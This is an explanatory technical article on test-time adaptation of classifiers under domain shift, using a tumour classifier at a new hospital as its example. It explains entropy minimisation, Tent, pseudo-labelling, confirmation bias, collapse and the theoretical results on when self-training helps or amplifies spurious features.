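# Test-time adaptation under domain shift, and when it amplifies the biases it is meant to correct

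## Adapting a trained model to a new domain without labels

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained model, or its outputs, while the model is in use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. They are needed because models tend to do best on data that resemble their training data. Researchers call the data a model was trained on the source domain, and the different data it now faces the target domain. The target data come without correct answers, so the model has to learn from guesses, usually its own. Adaptation can recover some of the accuracy lost in the change of domain if those guesses are mostly right, but it can make the error worse if they are systematically wrong.

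### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Camelyon17, a widely used test case, is one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled in *WILDS* to represent the kinds of shift that occur in practice. It contains small square images ("patches") of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether each patch contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Both sets are balanced between tumour and normal patches. The patients, the chemical stain and the scanner that turns the glass slide into an image all differ between hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar data that points to the stain as the main source of variation.

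How much accuracy a model loses on a new scanner varies between models. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a classifier for a related task, recognising how a laboratory preserved the tissue. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its home hospital, 81% on slides from another scanner by the same maker, and 56% and 50% at two hospitals with scanners from other makers. Hospital and scanner both changed in those last two cases, so the scanner may not account for the whole drop. Even at those two hospitals, given a random slide of each preservation type, the model scored the pair in the right order about 72% of the time. Its scores therefore still carried some information about preservation, which makes correction without labels conceivable.

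*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same sarcoma cases on three machines. Classifiers built on four image models lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, while those built on two others held up. The tumour-outlining model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* performed almost equally well on five scanners, with a mean overlap score between 82.9% and 84.6%. Adaptation has little to correct in such a model, but could still damage it.

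A hospital could instead pay pathologists to label its own slides and retrain the model, but that is slow and expensive. It could also ask for a model trained to handle many scanners, but *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) points out that this requires data from several sites in advance and retraining for each new scanner. Sometimes the supplier also withholds the original training data to protect privacy or profits.

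### Kinds of shift

Here $x$ is the input (the patch) and $y$ is the label (tumour or normal). A domain is a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which factors as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x|y)$. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule $p(y|x)$ does not. For example, a scanner might render every slide a little darker without changing the label a pathologist would give each patch. Most test-time adaptation methods are designed for this case.

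Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but tumour and normal patches each look the same as before. Suppose a patch's appearance is three times as likely under tumour as under normal tissue. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the correct probability of tumour for that patch is 75%. At a hospital where one patch in ten contains tumour, it is 25%, so the best prediction for the same image changes from tumour to normal.

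The relation between a single feature and the label can also change. Suppose that tumour slides in the training hospitals had a darker stain, perhaps because one cancer centre supplied most of them. Darkness would then help to predict tumour in the source domain but might predict nothing at the new hospital. Darkness is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label differs between domains. The shape of the cell nuclei is a stable feature if it indicates tumour equally well everywhere. This example is invented, but *AdaptMIL* (2026) cites evidence that the numerical features extracted by large pathology models carry hospital-specific signatures, which could serve as similar shortcuts. The relation between darkness and tumour can change even if the full rule $p(y|x)$ does not. A pathologist looking at the whole patch could give the same answer at both hospitals while the share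 of tumours among dark patches differs widely.

Xiao and Snoek use the term concept shift only for a change in $p(y|x)$ with the inputs unchanged, as when two hospitals annotate tumours by different rules. Unlabelled inputs contain no information about such a change, so no method that uses only those inputs can correct it. Real shifts often combine several types. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that changes in the inputs and in the class frequencies tend to occur together.

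### The adaptation loop

Most methods that train on the target inputs run some version of this cycle:

1. A batch of patches arrives, say 128 of them, and the model assigns each a probability of tumour.
2. The method turns those probabilities into a training signal, either by making up labels or by scoring how unsure the predictions are.
3. It computes the gradient of that signal, meaning the direction in which each adjustable number in the model should move to improve the score, and takes a small step that way.
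4. The next batch arrives and meets the slightly altered model.

A made-up label of this kind is a pseudo-label, and training a model on its own pseudo-labels is self-training. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the most probable class, so a patch with a 0.6 probability of tumour is labelled tumour. A soft pseudo-label keeps the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. The usual loss for either is cross-entropy, which is low when the model puts high probability where the label does. For two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's log-odds is $p-q$, where $p$ is the model's probability of tumour and $q$ is the label's. With a hard label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6, the gradient is $-0.4$, so gradient descent raises the prediction. With a soft label copied from the current prediction, the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. Soft labels must therefore come from another source,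 such as an earlier version of the model, an average of predictions over altered copies of the image, or a second model.

Entropy minimisation does without explicit labels. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is over the classes $c$:

$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$

The entropy of a two-class prediction is highest at a probability of 0.5, where it is 0.693 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It is 0.673 at 0.6 and 0.325 at 0.9, so gradient steps that lower the entropy move a predicted tumour probability of 0.6 towards 0.9 and beyond. The entropy formula doesn't include the true label, so moving from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the entropy by the same amount whether or not the patch contains tumour. The log loss, which does depend on the true label, falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if the patch contains tumour but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is normal.

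The strength of the push depends on the model's confidence. The derivative of $H$ with respect to the log-odds $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$, largest in size at about $p = 0.82$, and close to zero again near certainty. Entropy minimisation therefore has the largest gradient on predictions that are already fairly confident. With a hard pseudo-label, the gradient is largest for predictions nearest to 0.5, where the guess is least reliable, so many methods discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold.

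The usual argument for lowering the entropy of predictions is that inputs of one class form clusters, with few inputs in between. A boundary that runs through a cluster leaves many inputs with uncertain predictions, so lowering the entropy pushes the boundary into the sparse region between clusters. This can reasonably be expected to help when the clusters match the classes. If the most prominent clusters in the new data are dark patches and light patches, then by the same reasoning the boundary would move between those instead.

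### From pseudo-labels to Tent

The name pseudo-label comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which addressed a different problem, where a small labelled set and a large unlabelled set come from the same source. Lee trained on both at once, giving the unlabelled images no weight at first and increasing it gradually, because the model's early guesses at their labels were poor. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, adding pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee also argued that the method is in effect equivalent to Grandvalet and Bengio's earlier entropy regularisation, because training on hard pseudo-labels drives predictions towards 0 or 1.

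In 2019 Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training, which updates a deployed model through a side task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The model must learn the side task during its original training, so the method doesn't work on a model that was trained without it. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Tent, short for test entropy, needs the target inputs and a trained model that outputs probabilities and permits gradients. Its only loss is the entropy of the model's predictions. It lowered error on standard sets of artificially corrupted images and became the baseline for much of the later work.

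Tent relies on normalisation layers, which many image networks contain at regular intervals. Each layer of the network outputs a set of channels, and each channel records the layer's response to one pattern at every location. The normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each channel, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ keep their values from training. If a new scanner darkens every image, the channel averages change and subtracting the old $\mu$ no longer centres the channels.

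Tent discards the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and estimates new ones from each incoming batch, which removes any offset that all the patches share. It then takes one gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the average entropy of its predictions on the batch. All other weights stay fixed. The new statistics apply to the current batch, but the step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ comes after the prediction, so it takes effect only from the next batch.

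A model can reach zero entropy on any single patch by assigning probability 1 to its most likely class. Wang and colleagues answer this objection by noting that all patches in a batch share the same scales and shifts, so the model cannot adjust one prediction in isolation. The predictions can still all drift to the same class, a failure known as collapse.

### Which part of the model changes

Tent's choice of which parameters to update is one of several options. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) uses tissue images to compare methods that differ widely in how much of the model they change. The examples in the table come from that comparison.

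| What changes | Example | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation statistics | BN-Adapt | Replaces the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with those of the current batch; no training |
| Normalisation weights | Tent | Also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower entropy |
| Last layer | T3A | Rebuilds the template for each class from confident target examples; no gradients |
| All layers | CoTTA | Trains the model to match a slowly moving average of itself, and resets some weights at random to their original values |
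| Outputs only | LAME | Smooths the predicted probabilities so that similar inputs get similar answers |

Replacing statistics takes little compute, but it relies on the batch representing the domain. For example, if a batch contains 128 patches from one slide of healthy tissue, its averages reflect the absence of tumour as well as the scanner. A common compromise is to mix the two sets of statistics, $\bar\mu = \alpha\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_s$, where $\mu_s$ is the source value, $\mu_t$ is the value from the target batch and $\alpha$ is the weight given to that batch.

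Wang and colleagues also tried updating other parts of the model. Training only the last layer helped at first, then made the model worse as updates continued. Training every weight never beat the unadapted model. Yet on a harder shift, from computer-rendered objects to photographs, they got lower error by updating everything except the final classifier than by updating only the scale and shift parameters. A small update is therefore the safer default, though it may be too small for a large domain shift. Gradient updates also use more memory, because the computer must keep intermediate results. Niu and colleagues give figures of 5,165 megabytes for Tent on a mid-sized image model and 832 for plain prediction. Methods that only replace statistics or correct outputs avoid most of this extra memory use.

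A model can be adapted online or offline. Online, it must make predictions for each batch as it arrives, so the first patients get predictions from a model that has hardly adapted. Offline, the hospital collects a set of slides, adapts the model on all of them, perhaps several times, and only then makes predictions. Wang and colleagues compared the two on a shift from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. After one pass, error fell from 18.2% to 12.5% online and to 10.0% offline.

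Methods also differ in how long they keep an update. Some restore the original model after every input or whenever the domain changes, so a bad update doesn't last long. Continual methods carry each update forward, which preserves what the model has learned about the new scanner along with any mistakes.

### Confirmation bias

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own wrong predictions, grows more confident in them, and then tends to be harder to correct. The two-class example shows why. A normal patch to which the model assigns a tumour probability of 0.6 lies 0.41 from the decision boundary in log-odds. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the distance is 2.20, more than five times as far. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have excluded the first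 prediction but admits the second.

A wrong guess doesn't always end this way, because the patches share weights. If most similar patches have correct pseudo-labels, their combined effect on the weights can correct scattered mistakes. If most are wrong in the same direction, that effect can flip the correct ones too, spreading a systematic error. Tent's results on digits are consistent with this account. Adaptation from house numbers to handwriting, where the unadapted model had an error rate of 18.2%, went well. In the reverse direction, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two directions differ in more than their starting accuracy.

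Arazo and colleagues could use real labels to reduce confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain self-training with 4,000 labelled images gave 11.40% error, and blending pairs of images and their labels during training reduced it to 7.16%. With 500 labelled images, blending alone left the error at 32.10%, so they also guaranteed a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. Test-time adaptation has no labelled images, but it can take its pseudo-labels from a robust predictor, a separate or restricted model whose accuracy changes less across domains. This stops the model from training on its own predictions, but Niu and colleagues warn that an outside model can introduce its own biases.

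### Three meanings of bias

Besides confirmation bias, researchers use "bias" to mean at least three different things, and adaptation can reduce one of them while worsening another.

One is reliance on a spurious feature, as when the tumour classifier relies on a dark stain. Koh and colleagues include an example from text, where classifiers for toxic comments can learn to treat any mention of certain demographic groups as a sign of toxicity.

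Prediction bias is a difference between how often a model predicts each class and how often that class occurs. If half the patches contain tumour and the model flags 70% of all patches as tumour, it has a prediction bias towards tumour. A model with no prediction bias can still make many errors. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patches contain tumour, and the model misses 100 of these and flags 100 normal patches. It predicts tumour at the correct rate, but its accuracy is only 80%, and all 200 errors might still come from the stain.

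The third meaning is unequal accuracy between groups of people. A common measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup for which the model does worst. On one of Koh and colleagues' datasets, a model that recognises land use in satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Average accuracy can rise even as a gap of this kind widens. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and adaptation raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for the first group but lowers it from 60% to 50% for the second. Average accuracy rises from 78% to 86%, while worst-group accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

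## Proofs about models that learn from their own predictions

Suppose a tumour classifier relies on both the shape of the cell nuclei and the darkness of the stain, and darkness is unrelated to tumours at the new hospital. The entropy loss contains no term for darkness, so it isn't obvious why training on unlabelled patches should make the model rely less on darkness. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved that it does under certain conditions, but they also gave two examples in which the same training makes the model rely more on darkness.

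### A linear model with two kinds of feature

Chen and colleagues split the input into a signal $x_1$ and a spurious part $x_2$. A linear classifier computes the score $t = w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$ and predicts tumour if the score is positive and normal if it is negative. In the target domain, the two classes are equally common and $x_1$ depends on the class, while $x_2$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of both the class and $x_1$. In the source domain, $x_2$ correlated with the label, so the trained model starts with a non-zero $w_2$.

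Chen and colleagues replace the entropy with a simpler loss, $\exp(-|t|)$, where $t$ is the model's score. This loss equals 1 at the decision boundary and falls towards 0 as the score moves away on either side. Far from the boundary it falls at the same rate as the entropy, but near the boundary the entropy is flat and $\exp(-|t|)$ is steepest. In their experiments, training with either loss had the same effect. Each training step moves the weights down the gradient of the average loss and then rescales them to length 1, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling up all its weights.

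Pseudo-labelling with hard labels produces the same sequence of weights as minimising $\exp(-|t|)$ if the data are relabelled after every gradient step. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is the sign of the score $t$ at the current weights, and the supervised loss is $\exp(-\hat y t)$. At those weights $\hat y t = |t|$, so the two losses have the same value and the same gradient. Many practical versions take more steps between relabellings, often a large number, and for those Chen and colleagues offer simulations on Gaussian data instead of a proof.

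### Why the spurious weight can shrink

For a single patch, let $m = w_1\cdot x_1$ be the signal's contribution to the score. The spurious part adds noise with standard deviation $s$, which grows with $w_2$. Whether training shrinks $w_2$ depends on whether less noise lowers the average loss.

In a simplified case, training can favour either less noise or more. Let the noise be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. A patch with $m=2$ then has a score of 3 or 1 and a loss of 0.050 or 0.368, which averages 0.209, compared with 0.135 without noise. The loss curve bends upwards on this side of the boundary, so lowering the score by 1 adds more loss than raising it by 1 removes, and training favours less noise. A patch with $m=0$ has a loss of 1 without noise, 0.368 with noise of $\pm 1$, and 0.135 with noise of $\pm 2$. Moving its score away from the boundary in either direction lowers the loss, so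 training favours more noise.

For Gaussian noise, the second derivative of the loss gives the exact balance over all patches:

$\frac{\partial L}{\partial (s^2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,L - 2\,p(0)\,]$

Here $L$ is the average loss and $p(0)$ is the density of patch scores at the decision boundary. A gradient step shrinks the spurious weight if $L > 2p(0)$ and enlarges it if $L < 2p(0)$. A low average loss therefore does not by itself prevent the spurious weight from growing.

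### The theorem and its conditions

Chen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, with small enough steps, the length of $w_2$ falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ requires sixteen times as many. The algorithm doesn't require information about which features are spurious, and the result still holds if a rotation has mixed the signal and spurious coordinates.

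First, the signal $x_1$ in the target domain must consist of a few groups, each with a single hump that is neither very wide nor very narrow. Some classifier that uses only the signal must also reach a low loss, which is possible only if the groups lie well away from the boundary. Second, the starting model must have a low loss on the target, and its $w_1$ must have length at least 1/2. Third, the starting model must rely little on the spurious feature. With the constant that Chen and colleagues give as an example, $s$ can be at most about 0.17 even in the most favourable case.

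They summarise the conditions on the starting model as "decently accurate", but the conditions in the proofs can be very demanding. A second theorem covers a signal with one Gaussian per class and shows that training reaches the best possible classifier if the initial error on the target is below a threshold. By their formula, this threshold is at most about 0.8%, so the guarantee covers only models that start with more than 99% accuracy. Training can evidently work from a much lower starting accuracy, since in their image experiments it helped a model that started at 82%, though it hurt one that started at 72%.

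The main theorem is also weaker than its title suggests, because it guarantees that the spurious weight vanishes but does not bound the final accuracy. Since the loss depends only on $|t|$, all the theorem's conditions on the starting weights $w$ hold equally for $-w$, which gives the opposite answer on every patch. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves the same point for the entropy itself, showing that two equally confident models have equal entropy even if they disagree about some of the labels. A model that classifies every tumour as normal could therefore stop relying on the stain and still be wrong. The second theorem rules this out by assuming a low initial error.

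The assumption that the spurious feature is Gaussian also matters, because it excludes a hospital whose slides fall into a dark group and a light group. The example with noise of $\pm 1$ suggests that training there could increase the stain's weight once the stain contributes more to the score than the nuclei do, since noise of $\pm s$ raises the loss of a patch only while $s$ is smaller than $|m|$.

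### Two examples in which it grows

In the first failure example, the model ignores the signal, so $w_1 = 0$. Every score is then noise around zero, and a larger $w_2$ lowers the loss by spreading the scores further from the boundary. Chen and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because such a model would do no better than chance on the target. One might hope that a low initial loss would exclude it.

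Their second example shows that it isn't. It has a large group of very confident, correct predictions and a small group of uncertain ones. For example, suppose 98 of every 100 patches have a signal score of 10 or $-10$ with the right sign, the other two have a signal score of 0, and the stain adds noise with $s = 0.5$. The model is about 99% accurate and its average loss is only 0.014.

Nearly all of that loss comes from the two uncertain patches. Each confident patch has a loss of about 0.00005, and the loss curve is so flat there that removing the stain's influence would barely lower it. The confident patches are right, but they have almost no effect on the update. The two uncertain patches repeat the first example on a small scale, and a larger stain weight lowers their loss. By the balance formula, they push $s$ up roughly 350 times as strongly as the other 98 push it down.

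If the confident patches move from $\pm 10$ to $\pm 2$ and nothing else changes, accuracy is still about 99% and the average loss rises to 0.16. But these patches now lie where the loss curve still bends noticeably, and their pull towards a smaller $s$ is about eight times that of the uncertain pair. This model therefore sheds the spurious feature, even though its loss is higher than that of the previous model.

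Chen and colleagues conclude that there must be some continuum between confident and uncertain predictions, so that correct predictions still affect the update. The limit on how narrow each hump may be is meant to ensure this. In the first version of the example, entropy would fall as the model came to rely more on the stain, even though falling entropy is usually taken as a sign that adaptation is working.

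### Reaching a distant domain in small steps

Under these conditions, success depends entirely on the starting model, which may be no better than chance on the target if the target is too far from the source. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied whether unlabelled data from intermediate domains can help. In gradual self-training, the model labels data from a slightly shifted domain, trains on those labels, and then repeats the process on the next domain.

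The main example is a set of American yearbook portraits, which the model must classify by gender. A network trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years and 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them only to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, direct self-training reached 33% accuracy and gradual self-training reached 88%.

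The proof concerns linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $R$. Such a classifier can keep correctly labelled points at a margin, or distance from its boundary, of $1/R$. If no point moves by more than the margin between one domain and the next, a classifier that was perfect with this margin still labels every point correctly. It can then learn a new boundary with the full margin from those labels. When the classes are separable and data are unlimited, repeating this keeps the error at zero over any number of steps. Direct adaptation can fail completely under the same assumptions. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier with no loss on the source gets every point wrong two shifts later, and still does after self-training on that last domain.

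When the initial classifier makes some errors, the guarantee for one step is

$L(\theta',Q) \le \frac{2}{1-dR}\,L(\theta,P) + L^* + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new domains, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model before and after training, and $d$ is the furthest that any point of either class has to move. $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on $Q$. The last term is the cost of having only $n$ unlabelled examples, with $B$ limiting the typical size of an input and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The loss here has a maximum of 1, so no single point can dominate it. The class frequencies must not change.

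If each shift is half the margin, the first factor is 4. When Kumar and colleagues apply the step repeatedly, an initial loss of 1% gives a bound of 64% after two shifts and a meaningless bound above 100% after three. They also constructed sequences of domains in which the loss does grow exponentially, up to one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the growth in the bound is not simply due to loose analysis. An idealised version of the method recovers the best classifier at every step under stronger assumptions: each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the starting direction is close to ideal, and the class centres stay much further apart than they move in a step.

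The analysis also shows why the limit on the weights is necessary. A classifier's predictions already match its own pseudo-labels, so without a limit it can reduce its loss by multiplying its weights by a large number, without changing any of those predictions. Kumar and colleagues tested this with neural networks. Switching off the explicit regularisation lowered accuracy on rotated digits from 84% to 46%, and more unlabelled data did not close the gap.

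They also tested whether it is enough for the overall distribution to change gradually. Instead of rotating all the digits a little further each time, they mixed in a growing share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The overall distribution changed just as smoothly, but each new image was far from the old ones, and gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy. A hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time would be closer to this case than to the portraits.

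Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that adds up:

$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the source and target losses, $T$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path. The bound implies that some number of intermediate domains is best, and in the paper's experiments the target error fell and then rose as $T$ increased.

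The result of Wang, Li and Zhao limits how much harm gradual self-training can do along a short path, but it doesn't prove a gain over leaving the model alone. It rests on a lemma that any fixed classifier's loss can change between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. Applied directly to the source and the target, the lemma also gives a bound of $\varepsilon_0 + O(T\Delta)$ for a model that never adapts. The older analysis does prove a gain over not adapting, at least in the separable case.

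A different algorithm may keep errors from accumulating. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) trains each model against the worst plausible version of the next domain. It proves that errors then don't build up for mixtures of two Gaussians and for a more general class of distributions. The proof requires consecutive domains to be close together and to belong to a family of distributions with favourable properties.

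### Hard and conjugate pseudo-labels

Kumar and colleagues found that hard labels worked better than soft ones. *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (Goyal, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right label depends on the loss used to train the model. Many training losses have the form $f(h) - y^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector of scores and $y$ the label. At the minimum of such a loss, $y = \nabla f(h)$. A well-trained model should be near that minimum on its training data, so its scores alone indicate the label. Goyal and colleagues therefore use $\nabla f(h)$ as the pseudo-label in the new domain. They call it the conjugate pseudo-label, after the convex conjugate used in the derivation.

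For a model trained with cross-entropy, the conjugate label is the model's predicted probabilities, and the loss is the entropy that Tent minimises. This label changes with the weights, whereas the same soft label held fixed would give no gradient. For a model trained with squared error, the conjugate label is the raw score $h$ and the loss is $-\tfrac12\|h\|^2$, which decreases as the score grows in magnitude.

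Goyal and colleagues arrived at this after searching for the best adaptation loss by experiment. They represented the loss with a small network and trained it using true labels for corrupted photographs. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the search found a loss very close to a rescaled entropy. This loss gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. For classifiers trained with squared error, the search found a negative quadratic. They acknowledge that their justification holds only locally, when the source model is already reasonably close to the best model for the new domain.

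*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) compares the two kinds of label in a setting where proofs are possible. Inputs of the two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the best linear classifier points along $\mu$. The starting classifier must beat random guessing, which here means only that its weight vector forms an acute angle with $\mu$.

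With hard labels and squared error, training pushes each score toward exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Without noise, the part of the weights along $\mu$ converges to $1/\|\mu\|$, and the part perpendicular to $\mu$ never changes. If $\mu$ and the perpendicular part both have length 1, the weights end up 45 degrees away from $\mu$. This tilt doesn't reduce accuracy without noise, because every point is still on the correct side of the boundary, so "failure" here refers to the direction of the weights.

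With conjugate labels, each step multiplies the ratio of the useful part to the sideways part by

$1 + \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{1+\eta\sigma^2}$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the noise level. If $\eta = 0.1$ and both $\|\mu\|$ and $\sigma$ are 1, the ratio doubles about every eight steps. Hard labels are not always at fault, though. With the logistic or exponential loss, Wang and Wibisono proved that both kinds of label converge in the noiseless case, but only at a logarithmic rate.

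The fast result depends heavily on the noise being equal in all directions. The conjugate update for squared error amplifies whichever direction has the largest average squared value in the data, and with equal noise that must be the direction that separates the classes. If stain darkness varied more between patches than the tumour signal did, the same update would converge on darkness.

*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) proposes another way to get better labels. The method keeps a running vote for each input, counting past predictions made with above-average confidence. If those predictions are right more than half the time on average, the chance that the vote is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of predictions counted. After 100 predictions, the paper's bound on that chance is 0.15% if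 average accuracy is 80%, but 41% if it is 60%.

The proof assumes that errors at different stages of training are independent. This is unlikely to hold for self-training, where each version of the model learns from the previous version's labels. A stain that misleads the first version will probably mislead the next, and repeated votes then add much less information than the bound assumes.

### How a class disappears

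Confirmation bias can end in collapse, and *CAMA* (2026) gives a short proof of the last stage. If the model ranks the same class first for every input in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the average entropy. This lower bound is about 90% at an entropy of 0.1 and approaches 100% as training lowers the entropy. An entropy-minimisation step applied directly to the scores also widens the top class's lead, so the ranking persists. The premise is already close to collapse, but the proof shows that entropy minimisation will not undo it, whether the batch really contains one class or the model has stopped predicting the others.

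Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed the earlier stages. They define collapse as the point where the model stops predicting a class that still occurs in the data. Their classifier stores a mean and variance for each of two Gaussian clusters, assigns each new point to the likelier cluster, and updates that cluster's mean and variance with a moving average. They deliberately label some points from cluster 1 as 0, so that these points make up a fraction $\epsilon_t$ of those labelled 0.

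The wrong points pull the stored mean of cluster 0 towards cluster 1. With 20% of them wrong, it moves a fifth of the way across and then stops. For the drift to continue, the error rate has to keep rising as the mean moves:

$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}$

where $d_{t-1}$ is the remaining distance from the stored mean to the true centre of cluster 1. If this holds for long enough, $\epsilon_t$ reaches the true frequency of class 1, and cluster 0 stretches to cover all the data. A steady rate of mistakes therefore biases this model without making it collapse. In practice a misplaced mean would produce further mistakes, and those could supply the rise. The proof doesn't derive that feedback, because Hoang and colleagues set the error rate by hand.

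### How long recovery takes

A deployed model may face many shifts, and a hospital would want to know how long its predictions will be poor after each one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, published in May 2026, defined a quantity for this. They distinguish the task loss, which requires true labels, from the proxy loss that the method minimises, such as the entropy. Their central assumption is that the two gradients roughly agree for all weights near the original model:

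$\langle \nabla\psi, \nabla\ell\rangle \ge \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta$

Here $\psi$ is the proxy loss and $\ell$ the task loss. With a larger $\alpha$, a step on the proxy lowers the task loss more, and $\zeta$ allows for systematic disagreement. Excess risk is the gap between the current task loss and the task loss of the nearby model with the lowest proxy loss. Recovery complexity is the number of batches after which the chance of an excess risk above $\epsilon$ stays at or below $\delta$.

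For any method that sees only noisy gradients of the proxy, they prove a lower bound on this number:

$\tau \ge \frac{c\,C_\phi}{\alpha B g^2}, \qquad g = \sqrt{\zeta} + \sqrt{\zeta + 2\alpha\epsilon}$

$B$ is the batch size, $C_\phi$ measures how strongly successive inputs depend on each other, and $c$ depends only on $\delta$ and the noise in the gradients. With perfect agreement ($\zeta=0$) the bound is proportional to $C_\phi/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$. A simple method that takes one gradient step per batch comes close to it, needing at most

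$\tau \le O\!\left(\frac{C_\phi}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\log\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)$

batches, where $\Delta_W$ limits the size of the shift. Halving the alignment $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the recovery time, whereas a larger shift adds only a logarithmic factor. Dependence between inputs can be costly. If the statistical dependence falls to a quarter with each further step in the sequence, $C_\phi$ is 5, and a batch of 128 patches is worth about 26 independent ones. Patches that arrive slide by slide would be an example.

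The upper bound requires $\zeta/(\alpha\mu) \le \epsilon\delta/2$, where $\mu$ describes how sharply the losses curve. The theorems do not establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when this condition fails. The condition comes from the proof for one simple method, and the lower bound shrinks as $\zeta$ grows, whereas an impossibility result would need it to become infinite.

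The result also extends to a whole stream of shifts. With $K$ shifts over $T$ batches and a recovery time of $\tau$ batches, the excess risk is above the target for at most a share $\delta + (K+1)\tau/T$ of the time. For ten shifts in 5,000 batches, with $\tau = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 16%. The target must also be loose enough to allow for small changes within the stretches of the stream that are treated as stable.

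The bounds measure "recovery" against the nearby model that does best on the proxy, so a method can recover perfectly and still be inaccurate if low entropy goes with wrong answers. They also don't compare the adapted model with the original one. Zhou and colleagues' measurements of alignment may be more useful. Alignment was positive on three standard sets of corrupted photographs, and Tent improved accuracy on every type of corruption. When successive images were strongly correlated, alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed.

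### Conditions that need labels to check

A hospital could measure some of the quantities in these proofs on its own unlabelled slides. It could compute the average loss, estimate how strongly successive patches depend on each other, or plot the scores to check for a gap between confident and uncertain patches, as in the second example of Chen and colleagues.

The quantities that decide the outcome are harder to obtain. Without labels, we can measure whether the loss is low, but not whether the model is right or confidently wrong. Kumar and colleagues use the distance between tumour patches in one domain and tumour patches in the next, and likewise for normal patches, so computing it requires knowing which patches are which. Hoang and colleagues point out that their error rate $\epsilon_t$ cannot be computed without true labels, and Zhou and colleagues rely on the alignment between the proxy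 and a task loss that also requires them. Even the conjugate method usually benefits from rescaling the scores by a constant, which Goyal and colleagues tune on held-out validation data.

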